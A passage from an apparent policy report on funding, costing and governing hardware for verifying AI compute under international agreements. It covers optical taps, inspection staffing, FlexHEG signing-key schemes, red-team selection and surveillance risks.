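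The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round comes closest to paying for the tap. About three quarters of the recommended money was for companies, including $1.2 million for Amodo Design, which has since worked on memory wipes and fast splitters. Most was general support, which a company can spend on unpublishable engineering. Tallinn's $2.7 million was all for companies, while the Future of Life Institute's $1 million was for universities and non-profits.

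The two 2024 entries total $4.6 million. If Longview had also spent its full $10 million, the three direct sources would add up to $14.6 million, about half of what IFP wants for a single programme. ARIA's three programmes total roughly £179 million, including the government's contribution to the lab.

Some of ARIA's money may still help, because a team in the Safeguarded AI call could produce a formally verified gate for a data centre's outgoing traffic. Ammann issued that call in May 2026, and applicants in the latest round were due to hear by 30 November, though ARIA had reserved the right to make no awards. Scaling Trust is about agents that deal with one another safely, and the lab is about cheaper computing, so counting all of ARIA's money as funding for cluster verification would exaggerate the field's budget many times over.

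The joint British programme from DSIT, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre is harder to classify. It lists attestation for AI clusters, proof that a system is running exactly the approved weights, and monitoring of the fast links between accelerators. An inspector could use all three, but the programme's main purpose is to protect AI systems from attackers, so it could succeed without ever testing its methods against a dishonest operator. The three bodies planned to use the replies to shape technical pilots. The programme would be much more relevant to treaties if one of those pilots included an operator who cheats.

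### The bill for installation

A government pays to develop a tap once but has to install taps in every monitored cluster. Harack and colleagues find that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in both developing and installing new equipment. In the MIRI working paper, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system more readily if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a cluster with $1 billion of hardware, that means less than $100 million, and ideally less than $10 million. At $10 million each, equipping three such clusters would cost as much as IFP's entire development programme.

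These are targets, not measured costs. The best estimates so far cover only the taps. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of the building would add less than 0.01% to the cost of the data centre, or under $100,000 for a $1 billion site. Taps on the optical links between groups of machines inside would add more, 0.2% to 1.5%, or $2 million to $15 million, because those links are faster and there are many more of them.

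Copper cables inside the racks are harder to monitor, because splitting an electrical signal is not as simple as splitting light. A switch maker could add a monitoring outlet to its chips, or another manufacturer could add one to the small devices that refresh the signal along a cable. Either way, the inspectors would need a manufacturer's help and would wait at least a year for production to start.

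Verification requires paying for staff as well as equipment. Keeping one guard or inspector on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so four posts need 20 people. At $150,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, or $15 million over five years. The earlier pessimistic estimate for storing a year of traffic comes to about €7.5 million for a cluster of this size. With taps inside the building, the rough total is $25 million to $40 million, or 2.5% to 4% of the hardware cost. This excludes the sealed room, the power filters and the investigation of false alarms.

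Lost computing time could cost as much again. Monthly memory wipes that took a day each would take 3.3% of the cluster's time, worth about $33 million over the life of $1 billion of hardware. The 10% limit therefore looks achievable for a large cluster, but the 1% ideal looks realistic only for taps at the edge of the building with very few staff.

Confidential inference on an H100 reduces customers' capacity more than treaty inspections would, but it gives them privacy they want. A company that paid for inspections wouldn't have a better service to sell, and it would be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't pay. A law that applied to all large clusters would remove that disadvantage within a country, and companies would pass some of the cost on to their customers. Under an international agreement, each government would also have to make sure that its companies weren't paying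 for inspections that foreign competitors avoided.

Some of the costs could be divided according to which equipment each side trusts. In the MIRI design, each side could pay for the machines it brings to the sealed room. The inspecting state would also pay for its taps and inspectors, because it would be unlikely to trust ones supplied by its rival. The cluster's owner would pay for storing the traffic and would lose the computing time. The host government could compensate the owner, on the grounds that the agreement benefits the whole country. Checks on exported chips are easier to fund, because the seller can add their cost to the price.

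Inspections would cost more relative to hardware at small clusters, because guards cost about the same at a small building as at a large one. For a cluster with $100 million of hardware, the $15 million for staff would equal 15% of the hardware's value. Governments could subsidise these inspections or exempt small clusters. An exemption would be cheaper, but developers could then avoid inspection by building clusters small enough to qualify.

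## Who should own and govern the infrastructure and its keys?

Control of the infrastructure depends less on who owns it than on who makes a few decisions about it. For example, a philanthropist could pay for the design of a FlexHEG, the sealed processor that checks an AI chip's work and can halt it. A factory could make the device and a cloud company could buy it, while a government held the signing key needed to change its rules. The government would then have most of the power without owning any of the equipment. No single body can safely make all of these decisions, and a first system would be easier to trust if it could report on a cluster but not switch it off.

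| Decision | How its holder could misuse it |
|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Write a limit that only a competitor would reach |
| Signing updates | Install a rule that nobody agreed to, or block the repair of a flaw |
| Seeing the evidence | Learn a company's plans from its records |
| Admitting people to a testbed | Keep out the attackers most likely to succeed |
| Publishing failures | Hide a red team's success |
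| Switching chips off | Stop a rival's work, or threaten to |

By default, the chip maker makes several of these decisions, because it signs the firmware.

### Which body suits which decision?

| Body | Main incentive | Who can hold it to account | Can it outlast one grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sales, and getting new chips out quickly | Customers, courts, its home government | Yes, while its chips sell |
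| Cluster operator | Low costs and secrecy | Customers, regulators | Yes, but it is the party under inspection |
| Government agency | National security and domestic industry | Ministers, legislators, courts | Usually, though a new government may change its aims |
| Non-profit | Its mission and its donors' approval | Its board and donors | Only with new donors or customers |
| Community interest company | Its stated public purpose and its members' needs | Members, directors, a public regulator | Only with fees, contracts or more grants |
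| International body | Whatever its member states agree on | Those states | Yes, while they keep paying |

A non-profit or community interest company is well suited to looking after a design. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that commercial chip makers rush to beat competitors, and that buyers can't easily judge how secure the chips are. They expect an open project without that time pressure to produce safer chips, if governments or philanthropists fund it well enough.

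Two open hardware designs offer precedents. Microsoft's engineers developed CHERIoT, a design for small secure processors, and opened it to everyone in early 2023. According to CHERIoT (2024), Microsoft did not want to maintain a proprietary design but saw a benefit in other people making secure chips. OpenTitan, a design for a security chip, was developed within a community interest company and now ships in Chromebooks. Petrie and Aarne name it as a possible starting point for the guarantee processor.

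Rival states would not let a company hold the only signing key, because its own government could give it orders. The states could share the keys among themselves and create an international body to approve the design, monitor the factories and keep a register of chips. The results of attacks on the infrastructure should go to someone whose income doesn't depend on those results being favorable.

### CommonAI as a worked case

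CommonAI, a community interest company, runs ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab. A public testbed for taps and sealed cases would need a similar owner.

Companies House's *Company Overview for COMMONAI LTD (16148520)* lists a company limited by guarantee, without share capital, with a starting date of 23 December 2024. Such a company has no shareholders to pay. British law also puts an "asset lock" on community interest companies, which broadly requires them to keep their assets for the benefit of the community. The lock doesn't determine whom a company admits or what it publishes.

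Mishcon de Reya's *CommonAI* (2026) describes an engineering club that the law firm helped to structure. Companies, academics and investors join programmes and share the technology they produce. CommonAI will open some of this technology to everybody after a set period. A sister company, CommonAI Compute Ltd, gives members affordable access to accelerators.

ARIA is also a member of CommonAI. According to IT Brief UK's *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab* (2026), CommonAI operates the lab, while ARIA leads and funds it through its membership, starting with £16 million of the promised £50 million. Paying in stages lets ARIA stop a failing project, but it also gives CommonAI a reason not to embarrass ARIA, which will release the rest of the money.

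ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* requires each rack to have at least one outside partner, selected by CommonAI, that matches ARIA's support with money or technical work. This is a sensible test of commitment for a company with a new chip, but a red team has no product to contribute. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* shows a similar bias in the rules for Britain's public AI supercomputers. Trust and assurance is one of the priority fields, but the criteria include a company's relevance to British capability and its path to growth. A foreign team that is good at breaking seals would score badly on both. A verification testbed should admit attackers by a separate route and, as in Lucid's planned trial, publish the results even if the system fails.

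The lab's funding after the grant is undecided. ARIA has advertised for a director whose duties include working out the lab's long-term funding and governance. One possible source of income is the British government's £180 million scheme for buying new AI technology from start-ups and small companies, because one of its first four challenges is to make public computing more efficient. The scheme could also help CommonAI's members pay their share. Sir Andy Hopper, CommonAI's chairman, did not expect customers alone to support this kind of work. In *Digital Commons*, Hopper (2023) wrote that "a pure market solution will not happen" and proposed tax credits for companies that contribute to shared technology. A testbed for treaty equipment would have even fewer paying customers, so it should plan for permanent public funding.

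CommonAI's chief executive, Gavin Ferris, calls the company "unconflicted" in Tech.eu's *UK-based CommonAI launches to power AI startups with shared compute and IP* (2025). It is unconflicted in that it has no shareholders, but the people who run it have other roles. The University of Cambridge's *Sir Andrew Hopper CBE FIET FREng FRS* lists Andrew Hopper as chairman of both CommonAI companies and a partner in Cambridge AI Venture Partners, which founded the platform with the investment firm Anthemis. Ferris is also a director of CommonAI Holdings Limited, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for COMMONAI HOLDINGS LIMITED (16069377)*. Anthemis planned a fund to invest in AI start-ups and connect them to the platform, according to IT Brief UK's *CommonAI launches to boost UK & European AI start-ups access* (2025).

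Founders of a new organisation often hold several posts, and none of this suggests that anyone has behaved improperly. But if a company in that fund applied to build a rack, CommonAI would have to decide on an application in which one of its founders had a financial interest. It could avoid most of the problem by having outsiders make such decisions and publishing their reasons.

### Who signs a new rule?

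Dalrymple, who came up with the FlexHEG idea, wants to divide control between owners and authorities. Owners should be able to trust the device never to expose or alter their data, whatever later updates contain, and authorities should be able to trust it to block forbidden computations, whatever the owner tries. The authorities could block only what a published policy forbids, and the signatories could permanently give up the power to restrict certain things.

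Aarne and Petrie propose that a few major states or blocs each hold a key, and that chips accept a new rule only if every key holder has signed it. If the key holders cannot agree on a replacement before the current rule expires, a majority can extend the current one. Without that option, any one of them could refuse to sign and let every chip in the world lock down, or demand concessions in return for signing.

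Making extensions too easy creates a different risk. If one signature were enough to extend a rule, a state could publicly sign a strict new rule, secretly extend the old one, and keep using the old one in some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot approve two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

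The states could vote instead. If a rule needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it only with at least

*n* − *k* + 1

votes. With five votes needed out of seven, that is three, so a state with a single vote could not stop the others from slowing down the type of chip that it mainly uses. Major powers would probably insist on a veto. A veto has its own danger, because a state that discovered a flaw in the devices could exploit it and then refuse to sign the repair. It would be the only state not bound by the rules.

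Open designs let every side look for back doors, though a subtle one can survive inspection. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose that engineers from rival states justify every design choice to each other. Two blocs could also make the sealed cases for each other's chips, since each would want a case that the other cannot open. The same swap would not work for the processors inside, because the maker could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to stop the other side's machines.

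An honest design also needs an honest factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand, and photographing some of those chips in detail. If a factory slipped in 1,000 altered devices and the tests exposed every altered device they covered, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

Sampling has a 0.1% chance of catching a single altered device, and one such device may be enough to leak a model's weights. Sampling is therefore much better for enforcing a limit on large training runs than for protecting secrets.

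Limits on what an update may do are the weakest of the safeguards. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) concede in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that early versions probably could not have them. Engineers would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one, and put that definition in firmware that nobody could ever correct. Rule-makers might also prefer not to limit what they can change later. A cruder limit is to let owners refuse updates. Owners would then accept only updates that gave them more freedom, so a treaty that had to tighten its rules as AI improved could not rely on this method.

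### One government orders a change

Suppose a government secretly orders new firmware that copies customers' requests to its intelligence service. On ordinary chips, it needs the help of only one company, the maker, because the chips check only the maker's signature. Owners might refuse the update if they knew what it did, but the maker could bundle it with an urgent security fix.

If several states have to sign firmware, an order from one government produces only one signature, and the chip rejects the firmware. This works only if the signatories are independent and read what they sign. Suppose five of seven signatures are enough, and five of the seven keys belong to companies, agencies and charities in the same country. A single law could then oblige all five to sign. A signing scheme should therefore require signatures from a minimum number of countries, not just a minimum number of keys.

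Physical isolation could protect the owner even if the signatures failed. Dalrymple wants every core function to work behind a data diode that lets data in but not out. A chip behind the diode could still check its own location by listening to signed satellite broadcasts. In an offline training cluster, the spying firmware could not send its copies out over the network. But a cluster that serves customers has to send answers out, and the firmware could hide the copies among them.

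A government that wanted to shut down a foreign company could do so easily if it alone issued individual licences. A rule that chips must be near an approved landmark server would give less power to the server's owner, who could shut down a region but not a single customer. Aarne and Petrie also propose that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused to license it. But one friendly state could then keep licensing a company that breaks the rules.

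Signatures do not prevent a government from acting outside the chip, for example by seizing the servers or ordering the operator to hand over its logs. A government with its own chip factories can also start producing chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state could gradually leave an agreement this way, but think the delay would give others time to react.

These difficulties are a good reason to start with devices that verify but don't enforce. Petrie and colleagues similarly conclude that verification without forced updates is probably the best way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's idea. A government could not use a device that only verifies to stop anyone's work. If one side broke an agreement, the other could leave at once, without first disabling the restrictions on its own chips. The devices' firmware would still need several signatures to keep out the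 spying update.

### Experts with something to gain

AI companies are helping to write the SL5 standard, although customers and governments may one day judge them by it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the task force's executive track brings together decision-makers from AI laboratories with chip suppliers, data-centre operators and government representatives. A laboratory could argue for a requirement that it already meets, and a chip supplier for a feature that only its own products have. The draft leaves the cap on outgoing data and the approval of the building to each company. There may be good practical reasons for this, but it would also suit a company that wanted an easy test.

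The argument for letting companies help write the standard is that nobody else knows enough. Outsiders don't run training clusters, so they could easily write a rule that would halt one without making it safer. Hardware expertise matters for similar reasons, and Petrie and Aarne say that help from accelerator designers could greatly speed up their project. Excluding these companies would produce a worse standard. It would be better to let their employees draft and comment in public, with their employers' names beside their proposals, while people with no stake in the result take the final vote and choose the assessors.

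Companies that sell verification equipment would benefit from a law requiring it, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger, overstate how ready their products are, and ask for wording that fits their own designs. Nvidia has a similar incentive, because it would benefit more from a location rule that its own software satisfied than from one that required a rival's hardware. Lawmakers still need to hear from these companies about costs and failure rates. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of being misled by specifying what a device must withstand instead of which device to buy, and by waiting for an independent red team's report.

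Funders can also be too close to what they fund. ARIA commissioned the three FlexHEG reports, which call for more research funding and for policies that create demand for the technology. The first report's four authors include Dalrymple and Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Yet that report concludes that important parts of Dalrymple's original vision are probably infeasible for now. Authors with a stake in a technology can evidently be candid about it, but a funder should not have to rely on that.

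The choice of evaluator matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a device has a serious flaw and each of five red teams has an independent 50% chance of finding it. If an outsider picks one team and publishes its report, the public learns of the flaw half the time. If the funder hires all five and publishes only the most favourable report, the flaw stays hidden unless all five find it, and the chance of that is

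0.5^5 ≈ 3%.

Registering every test in advance would prevent this. Aarne and Petrie suggest related precautions for the factory. They propose that someone other than the manufacturer test the chips, and that batches be assigned to laboratories at random. They would also let security researchers obtain randomly chosen devices to attack, and reward people who compromised the production process. A funder could apply the same approach to red teams by paying into a common fund and choosing a qualified team at random.

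### Does it concentrate power or invite surveillance?

A government that can stop dangerous training runs could use the same chips to stop a critic's research, and a report meant for arms inspectors could end up with the police. Petrie and colleagues, who designed FlexHEG, acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse".

Sharing the keys among major states reduces any one country's power but may increase the power of those states over everyone else. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. He favours checks on chips under an international body like the IAEA, which would let countries without large clusters keep using openly released models. Aarne and Petrie would let smaller states share one signature as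 a bloc, giving them a joint veto but hardly any individual influence.

The reply to the surveillance objection is that governments will watch powerful AI anyway if they think it is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that chips can reduce how much they see. For example, an inspector could receive a signed statement of the operation count instead of the company's training records. Aarne and Petrie add that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. They would keep enforcement out of personal devices and let small clusters run anything.

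This reply is strong when a private check replaces an intrusive one. Checks on exported chips, for example, might let the United States relax its export bans. But the chip does not make a government give up an older power when it gains a new one. The government could demand both the signed statement and the training records. Since automatic checks cost little to run, it might also start checking companies that it would never have sent an inspector to. A right to refuse its demands would offer little protection if it could cancel the licence that keeps the machines running.

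Early versions would also protect privacy less than Dalrymple intended. In his original plan, the authorities would not need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues now expect inspectors to check some chips in person for tampering, which requires a register of owners and locations. Some rules depend on intentions that a chip cannot detect, so people would have to review more information.

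The reply therefore needs legal support. Aarne and Petrie suggest writing protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. A law that requires a new check could also name the reports and inspections it replaces, forbid other uses of the evidence, and expire unless legislators renew it. When the law came up for renewal, legislators would have to compare the promised privacy with what governments had collected.
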